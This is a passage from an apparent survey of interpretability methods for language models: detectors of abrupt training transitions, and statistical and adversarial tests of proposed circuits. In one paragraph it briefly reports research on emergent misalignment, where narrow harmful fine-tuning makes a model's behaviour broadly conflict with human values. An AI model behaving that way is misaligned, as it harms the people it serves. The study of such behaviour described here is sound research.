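Searching for a new circuit at every checkpoint would avoid relying on the circuit found at the final one. But comparing circuits across checkpoints requires the same caution as comparing them across inputs. Repeated searches vary, and testing whether a circuit from one checkpoint works at another is more informative than measuring how much the two circuits overlap. The search would also cover only the tasks that researchers had thought to include.

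## Detecting transitions without naming them first

Researchers can't list in advance everything a model will learn, so some have built detectors that look for abrupt change of any kind, and only then ask what changed. The four described here use different information: the loss on individual examples, the shape of the loss around the model's weights, the text the model produces, and summary statistics of the weights. These detectors should miss fewer transitions, but their alarms are harder to interpret. If nobody can find what changed, the detector may have found something new or raised a false alarm.

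### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve

Suppose a model learns ten skills suddenly, one at each of ten successive checkpoints. Each skill affects a different tenth of the examples, and learning it cuts the loss on those examples from 1 to 0. The average loss therefore falls by 0.1 at each checkpoint, from 1 to 0. On a graph this is a straight line, even though the model learned every skill suddenly.

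*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that real training is full of such jumps. In the example above, plotting each example's loss separately would reveal them. But real examples often need several skills at once. To get the tens digit of 347 + 285 = 632, a model has to add 4 and 8 and also carry the 1 from 7 + 5. If it learns to carry long after it learns to add digits, the improvement from carrying may be too small to stand out in the loss on that digit.

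Their method, POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), therefore divides each example's loss by direction as well. A model with nine million parameters is a point in a space of nine million dimensions, and training moves the point around. POLCA works as follows:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions already chosen. Later, discard directions along which movement raised the average loss, since the model was probably just oscillating along them.
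2. For each example and direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction. The main term is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, multiplied by the distance the weights moved.
3. Add up these changes over time to get a curve for every example in every direction.
4. For each direction, drop the examples whose loss rose and cluster the remaining curves. The clustering algorithm can leave out curves that fit no group.

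For example, if the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.03 along this direction, it contributes −0.06 to the change in loss. If another direction contributes +0.05, the example's loss falls by only 0.01, and an ordinary loss curve would hardly show it.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew which of the 5,000 answer digits in their test needed a carry, so they could measure each cluster's purity, the share of its digits that needed one. They also counted the clusters with a *hidden breakthrough*, those whose curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has already levelled off.

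| What the researchers clustered | Highest purity for carrying | Share of carries in that cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Loss divided by individual weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

The clusters from ordinary loss mostly separated the digits by position and missed carrying, while POLCA found both. However, POLCA's purity of 0.973 is for the best cluster in any of up to 50 directions, while ordinary loss had only one set of clusters to choose from. The random directions are a fairer comparison, and they reached 0.902. So most of the gain in purity seems to come from dividing the loss by direction at all, while the choice of directions matters more for finding late breakthroughs. The researchers also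 chose the directions and clustering settings that worked best on this addition task, so its results probably overstate how well the method works.

The definition of a breakthrough is also loose. It uses the point where a curve bends most, and even a curve that never jumps has one. The low figure for random directions is reassuring because it shows that the definition doesn't produce late breakthroughs everywhere, but it doesn't show that all of the 35.5 percent are abrupt.

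The second test used a 40-million-parameter language model trained on English Wikipedia. Nobody knew the right clusters, so the researchers labelled them by grammar. A program tagged the parts of speech of each token and the three before it, and a cluster got a label if one or two tags covered at least 70 percent of its examples at some position. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one labelled cluster. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, reading each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained phrases that rename a noun, and the loss on it moved in the opposite direction from the loss on a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

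This is weaker evidence than the addition test. Nouns and punctuation are common, so some clusters would get a simple label by chance, and labelling random groups of tokens would show how many. The labels also describe the text, and the model may use different mechanisms for two tokens with the same label. Rai and colleagues grouped examples by the edges a finished model uses for them, which is closer to grouping them by mechanism. POLCA groups examples by when and in which direction they improved, so its clusters are better seen as suggestions of where to look for a circuit.

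### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how *degenerate* the loss landscape is around a model's weights. The landscape is degenerate if the weights can change in some ways without affecting the loss, and the more they can change, the lower the LLC. Researchers often treat the LLC as a measure of the model's complexity. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour.

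To define it, take all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and let V be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, V shrinks approximately in proportion to ε^λ, and λ is the LLC. Four losses with a single weight w show what it measures:

- If the loss is w², w can be anywhere between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- If the loss is 100w², the volume is 0.2ε^(1/2). The valley is steeper, but the LLC is still 1/2.
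- If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. The weight matters, but small changes to it have very little effect.
- If the loss doesn't depend on w, the volume stays the same and the LLC is 0.

For a real model nobody can calculate this volume, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start from the weights at a checkpoint and take many small random steps. Each step also includes a push towards lower loss and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

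LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of data points and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If many changes to the weights are harmless, the walk stays at low loss and the estimate is small. For the loss w², a long walk with a weak pull gives 1/2, as it should.

The sampling can fail in several ways. If the push is too strong, the estimate diverges. If the steps are too small, the walk ends before the estimate has settled. If the pull is too weak, the walk can reach weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and the estimate may become negative. The theory also assumes the starting point is a local minimum of the loss, which is usually false during training. The estimates still tend to be stable in practice, but nobody has fully explained why.

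Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with three million parameters and no MLP blocks. They smoothed the resulting curve and placed a boundary wherever it briefly went flat. This gave five stages, and they then looked for matching changes in the model.

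| Stage | Training steps | Change the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous Token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | None |

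The match is encouraging because the LLC is not defined in terms of induction or any other skill. The LLC fell during LM3, which suggests that the model became simpler in some respect while part of a new circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain the fall.

They also trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Its training also had five stages. In the third and fourth, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, which its ordinary loss would not show. Measures of how sharply the loss curves, a more common way to describe a loss landscape, detected only one of the four boundaries between stages.

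The word "drives" in the study's title is too strong. The researchers showed that changes in the LLC and in the model roughly coincide, and left establishing a causal connection to future work. They also chose what to measure inside the model, so a stage could look meaningful because one of many possible measures happened to change during it. They found no meaningful change in the model during LM5, but it may have changed in a way they didn't measure, or the stage may correspond to nothing of interest. The LLC can't be used to tell which.

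### A score for each attention head

Many changes in one part of a model are too small to show up in the LLC of the whole model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied IOI, therefore estimated the LLC of one attention head at a time in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They let the random walk change only that head's weights. They also varied the text used to measure the loss. For example, a head that matters mostly for code should have a relatively high LLC on code.

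The researchers used the same kind of two-layer model, with eight heads in each layer. The LLC curves of different heads diverged over training, and heads with the same role had similarly shaped curves. By the end, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but on code head 1.6 had a clearly higher LLC than head 1.7. Ablating each head showed that 1.6 was more important for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

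Their most interesting result is a circuit that no earlier study had described. It predicts *multigrams*, common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them, such as an opening bracket and quotation mark followed later by the closing pair. A single head can handle simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in both layers. The researchers reached the circuit in several steps:

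1. Earlier work showed that a two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until about stage LM3. Cooperation between layers should therefore begin around then.
2. They measured each head's LLC on text written by a one-layer model, which contains only the patterns that such a model can learn. From about LM3 onwards, this LLC fell relative to the one on ordinary text, and it fell especially far for multigram heads in the first layer.
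3. They suggested that these heads were losing simple multigrams and starting to pass information to heads in the second layer.
4. They tested this with ablation and path patching. Late in training, head 1.5 needed input from the first-layer multigram heads to close nested brackets and quotation marks. For simple brackets, it hardly needed them by the end.

During LM4, a separate measure of how strongly one head's weights are set up to read another's output rose between the two groups of heads. Together with the patching, this is good evidence that the heads began to work together. It is weaker evidence that all multigrams depend on this circuit, because the patching used artificial sentences with brackets.

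Wang and colleagues used the LLC to choose which heads to examine, then confirmed the circuit with the usual manual tools. They already expected cooperation between layers, knew roughly when it should start, and chose a data set that would expose it. They also chose the number of clusters for the LLC curves by eye, because standard measures of cluster quality didn't work well with only eight curves per layer. Their approach reduces the need to guess which component matters, but a person still has to form the hypothesis.

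### Does the LLC give the same answer in every run?

Sceptics object that the LLC varies between training runs and can drift substantially even when no circuit is forming. If they are right, a neat LLC curve from one run is weak evidence that a circuit formed.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. Hoogland and colleagues retrained their language model with five random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. All five runs had stages LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into further stages. The runs of the linear-rule model agreed closely. Wang and colleagues trained three more language models with the same set-up and reported that some runs had no LM3 stage, because the LLC of the whole model never fell. But the LLCs of individual multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run. This favours the per-head LLC, which detected a change that the whole-model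 LLC missed in some runs.

The models themselves also differed between runs. Two of the four had only one induction head and one Previous Token head, while the others had two of each, so a detector that gave identical curves for all four would miss this difference. A researcher can check whether a difference between curves is noise by estimating the LLC again for the same run with new random steps. If the boundary moves, the difference comes from the sampling. If it stays but is absent from another run, the two models may have developed differently.

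The second objection is harder to answer, because the LLC measures the geometry of the loss, and weights can become more or less constrained for reasons unrelated to any circuit. In the linear-rule model, for instance, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero in the third and fourth stages, and the researchers think this partly explains why the LLC fell. A good control would be a network built so that no new mechanism can form during the period under study. If its LLC curve also has plateaus, a plateau alone can't be evidence of a transition. For now, the LLC seems useful for choosing checkpoints and heads to investigate, but too uncertain to count as evidence of a new circuit without further tests.

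### Distances between outputs

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to find changes such as melting without knowing in advance which property will change. The method needs only a model's outputs and their probabilities. The researcher varies one setting T in regular steps, such as a number in the prompt or the amount of training. At each point between two neighboring values of T, the method averages the output probabilities separately over the nearest L values on each side, then measures how much the two averages differ. A peak in this difference marks a possible transition.

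A simple measure of this difference is the total variation distance,

D = ½ × the sum over all outputs x of |p(x) − q(x)|

where p and q are the averages on the left and right. D is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no output can occur on both sides. One of the study's prompts was "T is larger than 42. True or False?" Suppose a model answers "True" with probability 0.05 when T is 39, 40 or 41, 0.10 when it is 42, 0.90 when it is 43, and 0.95 when it is 44, 45 or 46. It otherwise answers "False". With L = 2, the distances are:

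| Point | Average for "True" on the left | Average for "True" on the right | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 41.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 42.5 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.85 |
| 43.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 44.5 | 0.925 | 0.95 | 0.025 |

The peak is in the right place, and finding it didn't require knowing the right answers. A model that got every answer wrong would produce the same peak. Real models have too many possible outputs to list, so Arnold and colleagues sampled thousands of ten-token continuations for each value. They mostly used a related distance that is easier to estimate from samples.

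On this prompt, the curves for two models tuned to follow instructions or chat, with seven and eight billion parameters, had a clear peak around 42. The curves for the untuned models were flat, which suggests that those models didn't answer differently for numbers below and above 42. They may still have represented internally which number was larger.

When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is Pythia's tokenizer, which keeps numbers in a range just below 2021 as one token but splits numbers from 2021 upwards into two. Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenizers follow a different rule, had no peak there. The Pythia outputs do change at that point, so the peak isn't a measurement error, but it doesn't show that the models had learned something special about 2021. Comparing models with different tokenizers is a good test for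 transitions that come from the input format.

Peaks also appeared when the researchers varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. For one prompt, Pythia-70M had peaks at about 0.02 and 0.5. Its text was almost fixed below the first peak, sensible between the two, and disordered above the second. But a transition like the second one also appeared in a simple program that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores context, so this transition doesn't require any mechanism that connects one word to another.

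The most instructive false alarms came from training. With short prompts and L = 1, the distance between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. The researchers then compared the checkpoints on either side of each suspicious one and found that their outputs were nearly the same, so the peaks came from isolated odd checkpoints rather than a lasting new phase.

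Averaging over six checkpoints on each side reduces the effect of such outliers. A peak near 80,000 remained, at about the time the weights in one layer were changing rapidly. This could be a lasting transition, but one of the outliers was also near 80,000 and may have contributed to the peak. Some brief changes are also real. Wen and colleagues found that a model's arithmetic could collapse and recover between nearby checkpoints, and averaging over a wide window might hide this completely.

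Like accuracy, the distance can miss a change of algorithm. If a model replaces one mechanism with another that gives exactly the same output probabilities, the distance is zero.

A follow-up by Arnold and Lörch, *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, applied distances between outputs to *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model's behaviour conflict with human values much more broadly. They combined the distances with plain-English descriptions of behaviour, which another language model used to score the outputs. The scores help to interpret a peak, but they again require researchers to name what might have changed. A change that none of the descriptions covers would appear only in the distance.

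### Hidden Markov models of training

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for stages of training in summary statistics of the weights. For every checkpoint in many training runs, they calculated 14 metrics, such as the average size of the weights, their variance and how sparse they are. They then fitted a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. Each state has typical values for the 14 metrics and a probability of leading to each of the others. They chose the number of states using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra states. The states and the transitions between them form a map of the routes that training can take.

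Hu and colleagues tried this on addition modulo 113, the task Nanda and colleagues used to study grokking, with 40 random seeds. Some runs went directly from the first state to the one in which the network solves the task. Others passed through one or two extra states and took thousands of epochs longer. They call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to learn more slowly. Early in training, the weights shrank by a moderate amount in the fastest runs and by a smaller or larger amount in slower ones.

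The time spent in each state accounted for 97.7 percent of the variation in how long the runs took to learn the task. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a run that learns late spends more of its time in the states that come before success. The researchers say they are not forecasting.

The experiments that changed the training set-up are more convincing. With a normalisation layer and smaller batches of data, the networks learned addition about 30 times faster and all followed the same route. Removing stabilising components from an image classifier split its single route into a fast one and a slow one. The map therefore shows how much training depends on chance, which is hard to see from a single run.

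One weakness of an HMM as a detector of transitions is that it has to put every checkpoint in a state, even if training is smooth. If the size of the weights rises steadily from 1 to 9, three states with typical values of 2, 5 and 8 describe it quite well, and the map contains two transitions that never happened. The stable image classifier comes close to this case. Hu and colleagues describe its training as smooth, and the average size of its weights rose across every change of state, but the map still divides the training into a series of states.

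The HMM can also miss a transition that happens within a state. In the addition networks, the sudden drop in training loss as the network memorises its examples happened entirely within the first state. A boundary between states marks a change in the statistics of the weights, which may not coincide with a change in what the model does.

Curriculum learning means choosing the order in which a model sees its training data. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used the same 14 metrics to compare language models trained on data in different orders, and the selection scores favoured five states. The study treats this number only as a level of detail and keeps it fixed for all the orders, so that differences between runs can't come from a different number of states. This is a sensible use of the method, but it doesn't show that training has five natural stages, or that the five states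 correspond to the five stages Hoogland and colleagues found with a different method.

### Human choices and false alarms

All four detectors remove the need to name a skill in advance, but they leave other decisions to the researcher.

| Detector | What a person still chooses | Largest model tested | Signs of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLCA | Directions, clustering settings and labels | 40 million parameters | Random directions give the same jump |
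| LLC | Sampling settings, smoothing and what counts as a plateau | 3 million for stages, 70 million for single heads | The boundary moves when the sampling is repeated |
| Output distances | The setting to vary, the prompts and the width of the window | 8 billion | The outputs return to what they were |
| HMM | The metrics and how to select the number of states | Language models, including one that fills in missing words | The metrics change steadily across the boundary |

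The differences in size are mostly due to how much compute each method needs. Output distances require only sampled text, so researchers can calculate them for any model whose probabilities are available. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. For the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 hours of GPU time on a model with only three million parameters, though the compute needed seems to grow roughly in proportion to model size. An HMM takes little compute to fit, but it works best with dozens of training runs, and few people can afford to train a large language model that many times.

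The detectors also differ in which changes they can miss. Output distances would probably miss a change like the one Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia's head 4.6, which stopped acting as a Name Mover. The LLC of the whole model might also miss it if another head of similar complexity took over. A per-head LLC is more likely to detect it, and POLCA might register it as opposite changes in loss along two directions. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions.

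Agreement between two detectors is stronger evidence if they use different information. The LLC and an HMM both depend on the weights, so a general drift in weight size could trigger both. A change that appears in both the weights and the text at the same checkpoint is harder to dismiss. Even then, researchers have to find the mechanism before and after the detected change and test whether it differs.

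Researchers could also measure each detector's error rate by adapting Makou and colleagues' control experiment to training. They would need some networks that switch mechanism at a known step and others that never switch. They could then count the transitions a detector misses in the first group and the false ones it reports in the second.

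## Tests that can refute a proposed circuit

A test supports an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed it. For example, if ablating a circuit lowers the model's accuracy, but ablating almost any other components would have lowered it just as much, the result is no evidence that the circuit's components are special. Some of the tests described so far are weak by this standard, including Wang and colleagues' minimality test and the causal test that two different XOR programs passed. Researchers have since developed several tests that published circuits have failed.

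### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) tests an explanation by changing the model's activations in ways that shouldn't hurt its performance if the explanation is right. Suppose a researcher claims that a head matters only because it detects whether a name is repeated. Replacing the head's activation on a sentence with a repeated name with its activation from any other such sentence should then leave performance unchanged. If the claim is that the head doesn't matter at all, the replacement can come from any sentence.

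The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph and matches each node to part of the model. In one of their examples, the input contains three numbers. Component A supposedly checks whether the first is above 3, B checks the second, D checks whether either test succeeded, and C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so swapping A's activation between them should change nothing. The full procedure makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

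1. Pick a random reference input and start at the model's output.
2. For each component that the hypothesis includes at this step, pick a random input that gives the same value in the small graph. For A, this is any input whose first number is on the same side of 3.
3. For the components that the hypothesis leaves out, use activations from a random input.
4. Work backwards through the included components in the same way until reaching the input.
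5. Run the model with all the swaps in place, and average the loss over many reference inputs.

The score is the share of performance that survives:

recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

The baseline is the loss when the behaviour under study has been destroyed. A hypothesis that includes the whole model without specifying what its parts do would score 100 percent, so the score is informative only if we also know how specific the hypothesis is. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial versions of Redwood's explanation scored 88 and 84 percent. The full version, which allows more swaps, scored 72 percent.

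### Induction heads under causal scrubbing

The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of induction on a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. The researchers used web text that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

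Their first hypothesis was that an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the Previous Token head's record of the preceding token, and its value only on the token to be copied. They tested these three claims separately and then together, and did the same for four refinements of the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
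| 1. Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 2. All first-layer heads contribute, but changes in their attention from text to text don't matter | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 3. As 2, but queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 4. As 3, but with no swaps in the Previous Token head or in heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 5. As 3, but for queries, the heads that attend to copies behave as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

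Under the standard account, the loss was about 0.194, much closer to the baseline's loss than to the intact model's. The account's claim about values was nearly right, but the induction heads use much more information to decide where to attend than the account allows. The researchers preferred the fifth hypothesis to the fourth, despite its lower score, because it makes more specific claims.

The heads may still be induction heads, but this result shows that the simple two-step mechanism leaves out most of what makes them useful in this model. When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original induction head study, they guessed the score roughly correctly, so the simple account was probably always meant as a rough description.

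Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a head detects. In Wang and colleagues' IOI templates, for example, the subject is always the repeated name, so a "subject detector" and a "repeated name detector" would get the same score. Mistakes can cancel out too. Leaving out the Negative Name Movers makes the IOI circuit perform better, which could hide the damage from leaving out something useful. Redwood proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes.

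Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he attributed to the explanations being unimpressive. The results helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that explanations of modular addition had held up well under the same test. The low scores may therefore be due more to the complexity of even small language models than to an impossibly strict test.

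### Three hypothesis tests

It isn't obvious whether a causal scrubbing score of 86 percent is high enough for a circuit to pass. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set a pass mark with statistical tests. Each test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim the researcher rejects only if the data would be unlikely if it were true. Here the null hypotheses are claims in the circuit's favour, so a circuit passes if the researcher can't reject them.

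*Equivalence.* The null hypothesis is that circuit and model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt:

|P(circuit scores higher than model) − ½| < 0.1

In the independence test, the researcher removes the circuit and scores what is left of the model on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that these scores are statistically independent of the intact model's scores. If the two sets of scores are related, something relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. To judge whether a measured dependence could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles one set of scores many times and measures the dependence after each shuffle.

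The *minimality* test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. For each edge, the researcher measures how much removing it changes the circuit's score. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the added edges, repeating this at least a thousand times. The null hypothesis is that the effect of the circuit's edge exceeds that of more than 90 percent of these random edges. Rejecting it for even one edge means the circuit isn't minimal.

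Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were synthetic. They came from transformers that a program called Tracr built to carry out known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four were IOI, induction, "greater-than" (choosing a later year in a range of dates), and "docstring" (choosing the next argument name in a Python function's documentation).

| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
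|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | None, scores identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The study's main text describes it as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges stood out from random ones.

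The minimality failures are the most useful results because they show what to fix. The researchers could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20 percent of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found nothing to remove in their own minimality test, although they tested whole heads rather than edges.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

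A pass is also weak evidence when the test uses few prompts. If a circuit outscores the model on 20 percent of prompts, it passes with 10 prompts (p-value about 0.18) but fails with 100 (p-value below 0.001). Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests pass a bad circuit. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but its measured dependence rounded to 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed. Its pass may therefore partly reflect the data used.

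A circuit that fails these tests can still have value. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones, and found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. This is a weak test if random circuits of that size usually lack some essential edge, but it does show that these two circuits are far from arbitrary.

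### Searching for the worst prompts

All of these scores are averages or counts over many prompts, and they can look good even if the circuit fails badly on a few. To find such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, sampled 1,000 ordinary prompts for each of three tasks and 1,000 corrupted prompts to supply the activations outside the circuit. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs and ranked the results by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

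D = the sum over all tokens t of m(t) × ln(m(t) / c(t))

where m(t) and c(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. D is 0 if they agree exactly. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55 percent, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean about 0.015 percent.

In the main experiment, any ordinary prompt could be paired with any corrupted one, so the place and the object could differ as well as the names. The researchers argued that this is fair because the explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention places or objects. They also repeated the search with pairs matched as in the original studies:

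| Circuit | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Maximum, matched | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Even with matched pairs, the worst IOI result was about 15 times the mean. In one of the worst prompts, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", the name it is supposed to suppress. The prompt is an ordinary example of the task, so the failure can't be explained by the circuit being used outside its range.

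The researchers noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Scores grouped by object gave this idea some support. But a basketball appears in four of the ten worst results from the main experiment, including the worst. All ten of the worst matched prompts they list use the phrase "had a lot of fun at", so the wording may matter as much as the object. To separate the effects of object and wording, someone would have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

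The docstring failures had a clearer pattern. Seven of the ten worst results in the main experiment came from the same corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit usually output "file", although the function it was completing had no such argument. Components outside the circuit were therefore strong enough to introduce an answer from the corrupted prompt.

The greater-than circuit did best, although it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. Both results can be true because a circuit with many unnecessary edges can still follow the model closely. In the main experiment, the circuit did worst on prompts with late years such as 1694, paired with corrupted years ending in 01. Few year endings come after 94 and almost all come after 01, so the two outputs should differ most on these prompts.

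The search used random sampling, so it can miss rare failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that, with 1,049 independent results, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95 percent probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. No sample gives a similar guarantee for the maximum. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the researchers suggest counting them as only 1,000 independent results.

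### Is the circuit specific to its task?

A circuit could pass every test so far and still consist mostly of components that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task they did the following:

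1. Score every component on each of 1,000 examples, and keep the top 10 percent as that example's circuit.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these.
3. Measure *reuse*, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other examples.
5. Do the same with a random set of components from outside the circuit, containing the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks.

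The last step is the *matched control*. Removing any large set of components does some damage, and removing an MLP block may do more than removing a head, so a control with a different mix would be misleading. They define a circuit's necessity as

necessity = (accuracy with control removed − accuracy with circuit removed) / intact accuracy

For example, if a model gets 90 percent right when intact, 60 percent without the control and 10 percent without the circuit, the necessity is 50/90, or 0.56. Component-level circuits for most tasks had clearly positive necessity. This shows that the circuit matters more than a random set, but doesn't show that it matters for this task in particular. Li and Subramani therefore also removed the circuits of the other five tasks:

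specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

They used two methods to score components, EAP-IG and *relevance patching* (RelP), which calculates gradients differently. They also repeated everything with individual MLP neurons.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
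| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component-level circuits recur from example to example but are barely specific to their tasks. For example, with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit lowers a model's accuracy on addition almost as much as removing the addition circuit does. The neuron-level circuits are much more specific, but only a small share of the neurons used on one example recur across the task. The results were similar when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They tried learned features (units trained to represent single concepts) in one model, and those circuits behaved much like the ones made of neurons.

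The main exception was IOI, where removing the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged, probably because these circuits contain only MLP neurons and much of the computation in IOI happens in attention heads.

The gap for components may be small partly because the test is so destructive. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of them. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks probably ruins every task, and once accuracy has collapsed, the gap can't be large. Removing that many also leaves few blocks for a matched control. But Li and Subramani ran another test that is less open to this objection, in which they removed only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. Except for addition, this damaged other tasks at least about as much as the circuit's own task. Removing the addition components eliminated 95 percent of the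 accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. This makes it risky to infer a shared algorithm from shared components. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that 78 percent of the heads in a circuit for IOI were also used in a task about coloured objects. That could mean the model solves both tasks in the same way, or that it uses those heads for nearly every task. Comparing the circuits with those for an unrelated task would help to distinguish these explanations.

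The scoring method also had a large effect. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. An EAP-IG circuit from one checkpoint and a RelP circuit from another would therefore differ greatly even if the model had not changed.

### Testing many circuits, or testing repeatedly

Even a good test produces false findings if a researcher uses it often enough. Suppose each of 20 worthless circuits has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Testing one circuit repeatedly as results come in, and stopping as soon as the score looks good, has a similar effect. So does reporting the best score from many candidates as though only one had been tested.

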